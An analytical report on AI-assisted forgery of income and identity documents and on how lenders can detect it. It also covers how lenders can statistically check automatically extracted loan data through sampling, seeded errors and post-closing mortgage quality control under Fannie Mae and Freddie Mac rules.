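FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, reported that banks had filed more suspicious activity reports about deepfakes since 2023. Many of the schemes involved altered or newly created identity documents. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN alert fraud schemes using generative artificial intelligence to circumvent financial institutions* (2024), criminals used generative AI to open accounts for moving money. The increase in reports may partly reflect greater awareness among banks, so it doesn't measure how common forgery is.

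The British evidence is more about identity checks than payslips. In a 2026 report described in IBTimes UK's *What Is a Deepfake?*, the trade association UK Finance warns that criminals are using synthetic identities and manipulated selfies to pass remote checks and open accounts.

In August 2026, Australia's financial crime agency, AUSTRAC, announced the results of a review of ten banks. The Business Times' *Australian regulator finds mortgage fraud across major banks* reports that applicants had used inflated incomes, misrepresented employment and fabricated business activity to support loan applications. AUSTRAC said the coordinated fraud could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. The article doesn't attribute the fraud to AI.

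People were also forging income documents long before generative AI. National Mortgage News' *Mortgage fraud case shows AI's fake document risk* covers two guilty pleas in a Florida case brought by the US Department of Justice. Some of the crimes took place before the rise of AI. The case shows that false documents can get through a lender's checks, and AI may make them easier to produce.

Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* reports that 18% of 1,018 Australian borrowers surveyed had used AI to create or alter documents for a home loan. The survey didn't separate false documents from truthful ones, so its results don't support the word "fake" in the headline. Someone who used AI to tidy up a truthful letter about their job would count towards the 18%.

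Researchers also disagree about how convincing AI forgeries are. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, tested several publicly available image models and found that they could imitate the look of an identity document but not its structural and forensic features. Vinogradov concludes that people may overestimate the risk of forgeries that would withstand forensic examination. This is some reassurance for a bank that examines passports closely, but it is less relevant to a lender that extracts a name and a number from an uploaded image. It is also less relevant to altered payslips, which have few security features to reproduce.

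### What experienced loan reviewers noticed

Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, gave forged files to three people who had worked as underwriters or loan processors. AI agents made the forgeries from 47 genuine bank statements, payslips, tax forms and similar documents, used with the owner's consent. The agents replaced the owner's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three fictitious applicants, but kept the original layout, amounts, dates and balances.

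Each reviewer received one applicant's files and had to check identity and income and note any problems, including doubts about authenticity. They didn't know the files had been altered. Of 132 judgements, 115 were "clear". Reviewers raised concerns in the other 17, and in 14 of those (10.6% of all judgements) at least one concern matched a real edit.

All 14 involved mismatched identifying numbers, such as two versions of an account number in one statement. Ren and colleagues knew that the editing had introduced these mismatches and left them in.

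| Mismatched numbers in the file | Files judged | Reviewer raised a concern that matched an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Within the same document | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Only between documents | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

Reviewers' comments about how pages looked never identified an edit. In seven judgements, reviewers thought transactions looked cropped or edited, or that backgrounds looked inconsistent, but the genuine statements had the same shading and layout. Reviewers suspected three files only because of features that were in the originals, including a large transfer and an account with a zero balance.

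Software that compared every identifying number might have flagged as many as 101 of the 132 files. But Ren and colleagues didn't measure how often such a check would wrongly flag genuine applicants, who may have several accounts, or whose statements may hide different digits of the same number. A forged file with consistent numbers would pass the check.

The 10.6% is a poor estimate of how well underwriters would do. Only three reviewers took part, each paid $25 or $30 for work advertised as taking one to three hours. One of them later corrected a mislabelled submission, changing 18 judgements from "suspicious" to "clear". All the files were forged, so the study can't provide a false-alarm rate. The researchers also work for Scam.ai, which sells fraud detection. Even so, the study gives lenders little reason to rely on reviewers to spot suspicious pages.

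### What reviewers lose when they see only the fields

Fannie Mae updated its list of possible signs of fraud in August 2026, according to its *Guide Update 26-20* (2026). Its warning signs for loans on apartment buildings include mismatched fonts, misspellings, unusual spacing and sections that look copied and pasted. A reviewer who sees only "Gross monthly income: 8,450" can't notice any of these. An image cropped to the income figure would show its font but little to compare it with.

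The reviewers in Ren and colleagues' study didn't find any edits from visual signs, but cruder forgeries may still contain such signs. Losing repeated information could matter more than losing visual signs, because nine of the 14 supported concerns came from account numbers that disagreed within one document. When a field appears on several pages, the process described in UiPath's manual chooses one value. If the software discards the other value, the record will contain one plausible account number and no sign of a mismatch. A lender should therefore have software keep and compare every occurrence of an important number before it chooses one.

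The review task also affects what people notice and report. If a screen offers only "accept" and "correct", reviewers can't record that a value matches the page but the page looks wrong. They need a third option that sends the whole file to a fraud team, and they need access to the original file rather than just an image of one page.

### Software that looks for tampering

Wu and colleagues tested three detectors on their 812 forged and 812 genuine images. TruFor looks for traces of editing in any kind of image, while DocTamper was trained on documents altered with older methods. The third was GPT-4o, which they asked whether a number had been digitally altered.

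| Detector | AUROC | Accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.751 | 73.1% |
| DocTamper | 0.563 | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.509 | 53.5% |

Half the images were forged, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. GPT-4o's AUROC was no better than chance. DocTamper's developers had reported an AUROC of 0.98 on the kinds of forgery used in its training, so a detector's reported performance may not hold for new kinds of forgery.

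Even TruFor's result would be hard to use when few documents are forged. An accuracy of 73.1% is consistent with catching 73.1% of forgeries and wrongly flagging 26.9% of genuine documents. At those rates, a lender checking 10,000 payslips, 200 of them forged, would flag about 2,780. Only 146 of those, or about one in 19, would be forgeries, and the other 54 forgeries would pass. The lender could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging a document, but would then miss more forgeries.

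TruFor did worse on forgeries from a newer image model. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes a test of more than 3,000 receipts and forms forged with GPT-Image-2. TruFor scored 0.599, and DocTamper scored 0.585, close to its earlier result. People identified the fakes correctly 50.1% of the time. GPT-Image-2 itself caught only about 15% of the forgeries. That rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because if the model also called 15% of genuine documents fake, its answers wouldn't help distinguish forged documents from genuine ones.

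These tests used receipts and forms rather than payslips and bank statements, and the detectors had no training on AI-altered documents. Wu and colleagues, one of whom works for Scam.ai, expect such training to help and have released 3,249 more forged images for it. TruFor was better at ranking altered pixels above unaltered ones, with an AUROC of 0.916, than at judging whole images. It might therefore help a trained examiner decide where to look, even if it can't reliably distinguish forged documents from genuine ones.

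Laboratory results may not hold in a bank. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on forged identity documents, treats the gap between benchmark performance and real use as one of its main questions.

Software can also examine a file's metadata. A PDF can record which program created it and when someone last changed it, and may contain text that doesn't appear on the page. In Ren and colleagues' files, the original owner's name remained in the bookmarks of some payslips. No reviewer mentioned it, though the researchers don't know whether the reviewers' PDF software displayed the bookmarks. A program that compared bookmarks with the applicant's name could easily have found it.

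Metadata is weaker evidence when a file has been changed for innocent reasons. An applicant who combines three payslips into one PDF also changes the metadata, and a photograph of a printed payslip contains none of the original file's data. Some AI companies add metadata that labels an image as AI-generated. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* notes that people need a special tool to read OpenAI's version and that users may be able to remove it. A lender therefore learns almost nothing from a missing label.

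### Marks added by the issuer

An issuer can instead add a mark to genuine documents before anyone can alter them. *VeriOrigin* (2026) tests this approach with an invisible watermark and a detector that looks for areas where someone has disturbed it. On 100 pairs of pages from Wu and colleagues' collection, the detector located the altered areas with an F1 score of 0.955. After JPEG compression, the score fell to 0.319, even at the relatively high quality setting of 90. This would be a serious problem for a lender, because applicants often send compressed photographs.

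A digital signature is a more definite test of whether a document is genuine. The issuer's software calculates a short code from the contents of the file and signs it with a secret key. The lender's software recalculates the code and checks the signature with the issuer's public key. If someone has changed 3,450 to 8,450, the codes don't match and the check fails. *Why Lending Needs A New Trust Model* (Slikker, 2026) recommends electronic seals that work this way, so that a lender can verify who issued a document and whether anyone has changed it. Slikker runs Digidentity, a digital identity company.

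A small employer may not have a seal, and a lender can't check one on a printout or screenshot because the seal protects the electronic file. The "mathematical certainty" that Slikker promises can cover only who sealed the document and whether its contents have changed since. An employer that inflates a relative's salary can seal the false payslip, and the signature will be valid. The lender must also confirm that the key belongs to a real employer, not a company with a convincing name.

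### Asking the source

The lender can also get the information directly from a payroll provider, bank or tax authority, with the applicant's permission. An altered payslip then doesn't affect the income figure, provided the lender uses the source's figure and matches it to the right person. Because the data usually arrive as database fields, this also avoids most reading errors. Russo reports that landlords' screening is moving from documents towards payroll and banking data for this reason.

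The value of this check depends on how common forgery is. If 2% of payslips are forged and each false income leads to a $500 loss, a check that caught every forgery would be worth up to $10 per applicant. If 1 in 118 is forged, it would be worth about $4. Both figures may be too low, since an applicant who invents an income may be more likely to default than one whose income the software misread.

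Each source answers a different question:

| Source | What it can confirm | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Employer or payroll provider | The job and the pay on record | The employer is fictitious or helps the applicant |
| Bank | The deposits and the balance | The deposits come from a friend or a loan, not from wages |
| Tax authority | The income reported for a past year | The applicant has since lost the job, or reported a false income |

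Fictitious employers are a known problem. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Fannie Mae Warns Lenders of Fraudulent CA Companies* (2018) reports that Fannie Mae published a list of 34 companies in Southern California that borrowers had named as employers but whose existence it couldn't confirm. If a lender calls the phone number on the payslip, the applicant's accomplice may answer, so the lender should find the employer's contact details independently and check that the company trades.

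Professional confirmation isn't always independent either. Brownlee (2026), in *NAB investigation reveals involvement of accountants in major loan fraud*, reports that National Australia Bank referred several parties to the authorities over their alleged involvement in a loan fraud syndicate, and that accountants were among those implicated. An accountant's letter about a self-employed borrower's income is therefore weaker evidence than a tax record, although the same accountant may have prepared the figures behind the tax record.

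Access to outside records can also be a problem. OurTop10, the company behind the Australian survey, argues that banks should be able to check declared income against tax office records if borrowers agree. In the same article, Angel Zhong, a finance professor at RMIT University, was cautious about requiring access to tax information. Borrowers who refuse, have just started a business or earn their income abroad may have only documents to offer. For them, the lender could ask for bank data as a partial check and have a trained examiner inspect the original files, even if every extracted field has a confidence score of 0.99.

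## How large a sample shows that auto-accepted data are sound?

If staff check about 3,000 randomly chosen auto-accepted fields and find no errors, a lender can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.1% of such fields are wrong. This assumes that errors are independent, that the checkers miss nothing and that the extractor hasn't changed. In practice, a lender usually needs a larger sample or must make a weaker claim.

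### What the review queue can't show

In the running example, reviewers who catch 70% of errors correct 3,010 of the 30,000 fields in their queue. They would correct the same number whether the 170,000 auto-accepted fields contained no errors or 17,000. Corrections can even fall when the data get worse. If an upgraded extractor gave high scores to 1,000 wrong values that would previously have gone to reviewers, they would correct only 2,310 fields. A manager who watched that number would think the extractor had improved.

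The user guide for CSPro, software for processing census and survey data, warns that scanning errors can be "more insidious" and that verification requires comparing the data with the forms or keying the forms separately. A lender therefore has to check a random sample of auto-accepted fields against the documents, preferably by blind re-keying. Files that customers complain about can't replace this sample, because few borrowers complain about an error that helped them get a loan.

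### The 3/n rule

If a share $p$ of fields is wrong, the chance that $n$ independent fields contain no error is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and say it works for samples above 30. If a sample of 300 fields contains no errors, the rule gives an upper limit of 1% on the error rate. For 3,000 fields with no errors, the limit is 0.1%.

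Each error found increases the sample needed to support the same limit:

| Errors found | Fields needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

Even a good extractor will often fail to produce a clean sample. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit, a sample of 3,000 fields will be error-free only 22% of the time. The lender can't keep sampling until the result looks good, because each extra look is another chance to pass by luck. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), a paper on checking labelled data, uses statistical limits that remain valid whenever the checking stops.

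The number of fields checked matters far more than the percentage. A 1% sample of 170,000 fields contains 1,700 fields, and if all are correct, the upper limit on the error rate is about 0.18%. A 1% sample of 1,700 fields from a new form contains only 17, and even if all are correct, the error rate could be as high as 16%.

### Fields from the same file

The 3/n rule counts every field as separate evidence, but errors often cluster in the same file. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

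$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of fields checked in each file and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in the same file. If staff check all 17 auto-accepted fields in each of 176 files, they check about 3,000 fields. With a correlation of 0.1, these provide as much information as about 1,150 independent fields. If staff find no errors, the sample supports an upper limit of roughly 0.26% on the error rate.

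Checking one field in each of 3,000 files avoids this loss, but staff have to open many more files. If the first field checked in a file costs $0.50 and each further one costs $0.10, this design costs $1,500. Checking whole files would give the same information for about $960 at a correlation of 0.1, and about $2,150 at 0.3. It is cheaper only when the correlation is below about 0.19.

Margins of error also have to reflect this clustering. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, calculated its margins by redrawing whole papers at random 10,000 times. A lender could redraw whole files in the same way. If its sample contained no errors, every redraw would give zero, so the lender could instead apply the 3/n rule to files. If 176 randomly chosen files contain no errors among their auto-accepted fields, fewer than about 1.7% of all files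 are likely to contain such an error, whatever the correlation within files.

### Choosing which fields to check

A simple random sample gives every auto-accepted field the same chance of selection, but it may include very few fields from a small group with many errors. In the 2010 US census, the software accepted 86.44% of write-in answers and read 99.56% of those correctly, above the required 99%, according to *Testing Production Data Capture Quality* by Paxton, Spiwak and colleagues. Check-box answers were 99.98% correct. But in one small group, the race answers on one form where the system had recorded more than one tick, 18.66% were wrong.

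Paxton and colleagues could find small groups like this because they sampled 865,000 forms and broke the results down by form and field. To limit the work, they read the sample with different recognition software and had people enter the answers it was unsure about. They counted an answer as correct if the result matched the census data, and analysts settled the mismatches. They estimate that this took about one twenty-eighth as much keying as the usual double-keying method. However, their company built the checking system, and if both systems made the same error, it would have counted as correct.

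A lender with a smaller budget can use stratified sampling, in which it divides the fields into groups, or strata, and samples each one separately. This illustration uses score bands:

| Score band | Auto-accepted fields | Fields checked | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 119,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% | 357 |
| Middle | 42,500 | 1,000 | 16 | 1.6% | 680 |
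| Just above the threshold | 8,500 | 1,000 | 78 | 7.8% | 663 |
| Total | 170,000 | 3,000 | 97 | | 1,700 |

Dividing 97 errors by 3,000 fields gives 3.2%, which is far too high because the sample overrepresents low-scoring fields. The lender has to weight each error by the number of auto-accepted fields that the checked field represents, which is 119 in the highest band, 42.5 in the middle and 8.5 in the lowest. The weighted total is 1,700 errors, or 1.0% of all auto-accepted fields.

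Stratifying reduces the margin of error for the overall rate only slightly here, from ±0.36 percentage points for a simple random sample of the same size to about ±0.32. It reduces the margin for the lowest band much more, from ±4.3 points to ±1.7, because a simple random sample would include only about 150 fields from that band.

The lender can also stratify by risk, checking more fields from new forms or more incomes that only just qualify an applicant for a loan. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* directs checks towards the labels whose correction would most affect the final result, and finds that this saves more work when the groups differ more. But every group needs some checks, because no weighting can reveal errors among fields the lender never samples. Even then, a very small sample can make the estimate too sensitive to single errors. If staff checked only 100 fields in the highest band,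 one error would add 1,190 to the estimated total.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining separate 3/n limits gives a more pessimistic result than intended. Suppose a lender checks 300 fields from each of ten equally common forms and finds no errors. Each form has a limit of 1%, so the average is also 1%, but treating the 3,000 fields as one sample gives an overall limit of 0.1%. The lender can therefore claim an error rate below 0.1% overall, but only below 1% for any one form.

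### Correcting for errors that checkers miss

Checkers who catch 70% of errors report a true rate of 1% as 0.7%. Dividing by 0.7 recovers the true rate, provided they never mark a correct value as wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In this report's notation,

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - f}{d - f}$$

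where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the reported error rate, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the share of correct values that checkers mark as wrong. Even a small $f$ matters because nearly all the fields are correct. If it is 0.2%, checkers will report about 0.9%, and dividing by 0.7 alone would give 1.28%. Having a second person compare every reported error with the document removes most of this problem.

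Finding no errors in a sample is also weaker evidence when reviewers miss some. If they catch 70% of errors, the upper limit on the error rate becomes $3/(0.7n)$, so the lender needs about 4,300 fields with no errors found to support a rate below 0.1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting for a checker's mistakes becomes unstable when the checker is poor, because the correction divides by a number close to zero.

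*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an automated checker that missed most defects, argues that a near-zero error rate from such a checker gives no information about the true rate. That is too strong if the lender knows what share of errors the checker catches. If it catches 20%, a sample of 3,000 fields with no reported errors still supports an upper limit of 0.5% on the true error rate. But even a very large sample won't reveal a kind of error that the checker can't recognise.

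### Measuring the detection rate with seeded errors

To measure the detection rate, a lender can plant errors in fields whose correct values it already knows. Software changes the value in a test copy, leaves the document image unchanged and mixes the field into the sample. If staff re-key the sample without seeing the extracted values, the test shows whether they enter the right value and resolve the mismatch correctly. The software must keep planted values out of the real records.

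If checkers catch 150 of 200 seeded errors, the estimated detection rate is 75%, give or take 6 points:

$$0.75 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} = 0.75 \pm 0.06$$

Suppose they also find 21 real errors in 3,000 fields, or 0.7%. Corrected for the errors they miss, the rate is 0.93%, with a margin of about 0.4 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the small number of real errors found, so checking more fields would narrow the margin much more than planting more errors.

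The seeded errors must resemble the real ones, because people catch some kinds far more often than others. At the rates Beck and colleagues measured, a lender that seeds only altered digits would find a detection rate of 82%, even though the rate for its real mix of errors might be 55%. It would then correct a reported error rate of 0.7% to 0.85% instead of 1.27%.

Seeding can also change how carefully people look. Many airports use threat image projection, which adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats more common, gives screeners feedback and records how well they do. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that hadn't. They add that performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily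 find out which settings work best.

In their final experiment, which used letters instead of luggage, seeding raised detection of rare targets from 68.7% to 74.4%. Detection of the letter they planted most often rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the letter they planted less often improved only when participants received feedback. A lender should therefore tell checkers which seeded errors they missed, especially the rarer kinds.

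This benefit complicates the measurement. Adding 200 seeded errors to 3,000 fields with a 1% error rate raises the share of wrong values to about 7%. The measured detection rate can be used to correct that sample, because the same people checked the real and seeded errors under the same conditions, but it may be too high for a later sample without seeded errors.

### Accepting a batch without estimating its error rate

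The main purpose of acceptance sampling is to decide from a sample whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, "not to estimate the quality of the lot", according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?* from NIST, the US standards agency. It gives the example of bullets, which the military tested this way in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but shipping them untested could have been disastrous in battle.

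The simplest design in NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* checks $n$ items and rejects the batch if more than $c$ are defective. Suppose a lender wants to accept most batches with an error rate of 0.5% and reject most with 1.5%. It could check 1,000 fields and accept the batch if it found no more than nine errors. With independent errors and perfect checkers, the chances are:

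| True error rate | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% |
| 1.0% | 46% |
| 1.5% | 7% |
| 2.0% | 0.5% |

NIST calls the curve through such points the operating characteristic curve. The 3% chance of rejecting a good batch is the producer's risk, and the 7% chance of accepting a bad one is the consumer's risk. A batch with nine errors in its sample passes, but its true error rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 1.7%. A pass therefore doesn't support a lender's claim that the error rate is below 0.5%.

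Staff can check every field in a rejected batch. If every batch starts with a 1% error rate, this lowers the average rate to about 0.46%, according to NIST's formula. The formula assumes that staff find every error in the batches they check. If they found only 70%, the average would be about 0.62%. Staff would check an average of about 92,600 fields per batch, at a cost of roughly $46,000. Acceptance sampling works better when most batches are clearly good or clearly bad.

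### When a sample should change the process

When captured data miss their accuracy target, the U.S. Census Bureau's quality standards suggest steps such as repairing the batch, retraining keyers, or adjusting the software and retesting it. A lender can use the cost of errors to decide when to lower coverage. In the running example, review is worth paying for when more than 2.9% of values are wrong. In the lowest score band of the earlier table, 7.8% are wrong. Sending that band's 8,500 fields to reviewers would cost $4,250 and remove about 464 errors that would otherwise cost $11,600. Coverage would fall from 85% to about 81%.

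For income, where an error costs $500, the break-even error rate is 0.14%. If checkers catch 70% of errors, they would need to find none in a sample of about 3,000 incomes to support a lower rate. That is more than a third of the roughly 8,500 incomes auto-accepted in the running example, so the lender would probably have to gather the evidence over several batches.

Errors with a shared cause call for halting auto-acceptance, because the next document of that kind will probably be wrong too. Suppose three of the 30 fields sampled from one payslip form are wrong. If the form had the usual 1% error rate and errors were independent, this would happen about once in 300 samples. A lender that checked 50 forms this way every month would expect about two false alarms a year. That is tolerable if each halt affects only one form, but a faulty OCR update could require halting auto-acceptance everywhere.

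The lender should also re-check past files if the fault could have affected decisions. If a new form supplied 1,700 auto-accepted fields and 18% were wrong, re-checking them would cost $850 and correct about 214 errors, or about $4 per error. Re-checking all 170,000 auto-accepted fields would cost about $71 per error corrected. Census staff likewise reprocessed more than 3 million forms to fix problems such as those in the race answers, even though overall accuracy met the contract. Coon, Osborne and Muenzer (2012), in *2010 Census Decennial Response Integration System Paper Questionnaire Data Capture Assessment Report*, judge the work cost-effective because it improved quality.

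The sampling rate determines how many errors a new fault causes before anyone finds it. If staff check a random 1% of auto-accepted fields and catch 70% of the errors in them, they find about one error in every 143. If a fault produces 50 wrong incomes a month, they would take nearly three months, on average, to find the first one.

Software can also adjust the threshold after each check. In the method from *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026), people check every value below the threshold and a random share of those above it. Each error they find above the threshold raises it, and each field without such an error lowers it slightly. If they check 2% of the values above the threshold, and the lender wants no more than 0.5% of all fields to be both wrong and unchecked, one such error raises the threshold by as much as about 9,800 fields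 without one lower it.

This method's guarantee holds even if the documents or the extractor change, but the limit it guarantees can be well above the target. With a step size of 0.001, each error found above the threshold raises the threshold by about 0.05, and the guaranteed limit over 200,000 fields is about 1%, twice the target. The method also assumes that checkers are always right. If they catch only 70% of errors, the share of fields that are wrong and unread would settle near 0.7%. Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on screening chatbot replies and labelling text and images, but not on financial documents.

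### When the evidence has to start again

A lender should set its sampling rules before it sees the results. Suppose a sample of 3,000 fields contains four errors, all with scores below 0.985. The lender could raise its threshold to 0.985, remove the fields below it and call the remaining 2,400 clean. But the 3/n rule would no longer apply, because the lender chose the threshold to exclude those errors. It would need a fresh sample to test the new threshold. The guarantees in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) likewise hold only if the selection rule was fixed before anyone examined the sample's labels.

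A new model, prompt or OCR version also makes the old error rate unreliable. The lender can test the new extractor at little cost on documents with known values. The test needs verified fields from the review queue as well as previously auto-accepted ones, because the new extractor may accept fields that the old one sent to reviewers. Even then, a test on old documents can't measure how well the extractor handles new ones.

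*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) sets the threshold for each batch using a sample from that batch instead of past ones. The limit applies to that batch, so future documents don't have to resemble past ones. But every batch needs its own sample, which is expensive for a lender that processes a few hundred files at a time.

While staff are still reading every field of a new document type, the lender can record which values the system would have accepted, with little extra work. If staff catch 70% of errors and find none in about 430 of these values, taken from different files, that would support an error rate below 1% among the values the system would accept.

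## What does quality control after a mortgage closes reveal about extraction?

US lenders re-examine a sample of their mortgages after closing, when the borrower has signed and the loan has been paid out. A review can show that the income in one loan was misread, but these reviews are a poor way to measure how often this happens, because a lender that closes 300 loans a month may sample only 30. A defect recorded against a whole loan also doesn't show which field was wrong or which person or software caused the error.

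### Why closed loans come back

Lenders often sell their mortgages to Fannie Mae or its competitor Freddie Mac, or insure them through the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency. The lender promises that each loan meets the buyer's or insurer's rules. If it doesn't, the lender may have to buy the loan back or cover the loss. Certified Credit's *What Happens After the Loan Closes?*, a vendor's guide, warns that a repurchase demand can arrive months after closing. Hollier's *Freddie Continues to Update Quality Control Efforts* (2025) reports that Freddie Mac has been piloting an alternative to repurchase for loans whose borrowers are keeping up their payments.

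Freddie Mac checks a sample of the loans it buys against the terms of sale, and Fannie Mae (2019) describes a random sample plus targeted reviews. Both require lenders to run their own quality control, so a lender can find a defect before the buyer does.

### Which loans a lender has to check

Fannie Mae's *D1-3-01, Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026) requires lenders to select loans at least monthly and to finish selection, review, rebuttal and reporting within 90 days of the month the loan was paid out. The random sample must be either 10% of all loans or a statistically valid sample with 95% confidence and 2% precision over six months. Every loan in the sample gets a full-file review.

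If 2% precision means a margin of two percentage points, and the lender expects 5% of loans to be defective, the two options compare like this:

| Loans closed per month | 10% sample over six months | Statistical sample over six months |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 180 | about 365 |
| 1,000 | 600 | about 425 |
| 3,000 | 1,800 | about 445 |

A small lender therefore has good reason to choose the 10% option, even though it gives a less precise defect rate.

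Lenders must also choose some closed loans because they look risky, including those with a high risk of fraud and those that default early. A lender could use this discretionary sample to test extraction by picking loans with payslips in a new layout, or incomes the system accepted automatically in the first month after an upgrade.

Some reviews happen before closing, while the lender can still correct the loan. Fannie Mae's *D1-2-01, Lender Prefunding Quality Control Review Process* (2026) requires full-file reviews and also allows component reviews, which cover a single element such as income. Until April 2026, lenders had to review at least 10% of loans at this stage. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2026-03)* (2026) removed that minimum, so lenders can now base the sample size on risk. For extraction errors, reviewing 100 incomes before closing may be more useful than fully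 reviewing a few files afterwards.

### What 30 loans can show

If a lender samples 30 of its 300 loans in a month and finds no defects, the 95% upper limit on its defect rate is still about 9.5%. Pooling six months of clean samples, or 180 loans, lowers the limit to about 1.7%, but only if the extractor, forms and review process stayed the same throughout.

In the running example, about 1.5% of fields are still wrong after review. If that rate applies to income, four or five of each month's 300 loans have a wrong income. A sample of 30 would include at least one of them in only about 36% of months.

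New faults can also go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a payroll provider changes its payslip and the extractor then gets the income wrong in three loans a month. Each month's sample has a 27% chance of including at least one of the three, so on average it would take nearly four months to draw one. The review and report could take another three months. By then about 20 affected loans would have closed, even if the reviewer caught the error in the first affected loan sampled.

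The lender can learn much more from the same 30 files by recording every field that differs from its document, whether or not the difference affects the loan. At 20 fields per file, that is 600 fields, about nine of them wrong in the running example. Over a year, the lender would check 7,200 fields, enough to estimate the error rate with a margin of about 0.3 percentage points, or somewhat more if errors cluster in the same files. Reviewers already have the documents open, so this adds fairly little work.

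### Checking the loan data against the documents

The comparison of underwriting data with source documents is the part of the review most relevant to extraction. Fannie Mae's *D1-3-02, Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review of Approval Conditions* (2026) sets out the steps for loans assessed by Desktop Underwriter (DU), its automated underwriting software. If the data and documents differ, the lender first checks whether the difference is within Fannie Mae's tolerances. If it isn't, the lender resubmits the loan to DU with the correct data, or assesses it by hand if resubmission isn't possible. The lender then determines whether the loan was eligible when sold and, if it wasn't, reports it to Fannie Mae. A lender that fails to resubmit a loan when required loses DU's limited protection against later claims.

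Freddie Mac's *3402.6* (2016) likewise required lenders to check the data entered in its underwriting software for every sampled loan against payslips, tax returns and other documents.

These steps assess eligibility, so they can pass over serious extraction errors. If the extractor reads an income of 3,450 as 8,450, correcting the figure makes the loan ineligible if it required an income of 5,000 but not if it required only 3,000, even though the extraction error is the same.

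Errors that understate income are even less likely to appear. If the extractor reads an income of 8,450 as 3,450, the lender may reject an applicant who qualified. The loan then never closes, so it can't enter a sample of closed loans. A lender that wants to find these errors has to sample its rejected applications too.

### Asking the source again

Comparing the record with the payslip can't expose a false payslip. For that, lenders reverify information with its source. Fannie Mae's *D1-3-03, Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Reverifications* (2025) covers income, employment, assets, credit history, the property and occupancy. For income and employment, the lender needs updated records, since a copy of the original verification can't show that nothing changed before closing. Combining this with the payslip helps to separate the possible causes of a wrong income:

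| Income in the loan record | On the payslip | Confirmed by the employer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,450 | 3,450 | 3,450 | The extractor or a member of staff got the figure wrong |
| 8,450 | 8,450 | 3,450 | The payslip is forged or contains a mistake |
| 3,450 | 3,450 | 2,900 | Pay has fallen, or the payslip included overtime |

Fannie Mae reduced these checks in April 2026, and the changes are compulsory for reviews from 1 July. Lenders now have to reverify only the random sample. They don't have to reverify income or asset data that came directly from an approved vendor, and they need tax transcripts from the US tax authority only if they used tax returns to establish income.

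The vendor exemption is reasonable for extraction, because when data arrive as database fields, there is no payslip to misread. The other two changes remove useful evidence. The lender must still reverify a salaried borrower's income, but it no longer needs a tax transcript as an additional check. If a lender targets 20 loans with a suspicious payslip layout, it can now finish the review without contacting any employer. That review would find misreadings but could miss false payslips.

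### What a defect category leaves out

Lenders define their own severity levels, but Fannie Mae's *D1-1-01, Lender Quality Control Programs, Plans, and Processes* (2025) requires them to assign the highest level to any loan that was ineligible when sold. Lenders set a target for the share of loans at this level, compare their results with it at least quarterly and reconsider it at least once a year. They must report an ineligible loan to Fannie Mae within 30 days of confirming the defect, and Fannie Mae clarified in 2025 that the 30 days run from the publication of the quality control report.

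Fannie Mae's *D1-1-03, Lender Quality Control Reporting* (2026) requires monthly reports to management, consistent defect categories and at least three months of trends. Fannie Mae stopped requiring subcategories in April 2026, and it no longer requires lenders' written action plans to name root causes and responsible parties. This saves paperwork, but a lender could now meet the reporting rules with an "income" category that mixes misread payslips, forged payslips and mistakes in calculating overtime.

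The most common categories don't settle the matter either. In Inside Mortgage Finance's *Freddie*, Chris Mock, who runs quality control for Freddie Mac's single-family loans, names missing documentation, insufficient funds to close and insufficient income as the top three. Freddie Mac has a financial interest in finding defects, since it buys the loans and can seek remedies from lenders. Each category could include extraction errors:

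| Defect | How extraction could cause it | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing documentation | Software files a payslip under the wrong document type | The lender never asked for it |
| Insufficient funds to close | The extractor takes the balance of a different account | The lender counted a gift that never arrived |
| Insufficient income | The extractor takes the year-to-date total as monthly pay | The lender counted a one-off bonus as regular income |

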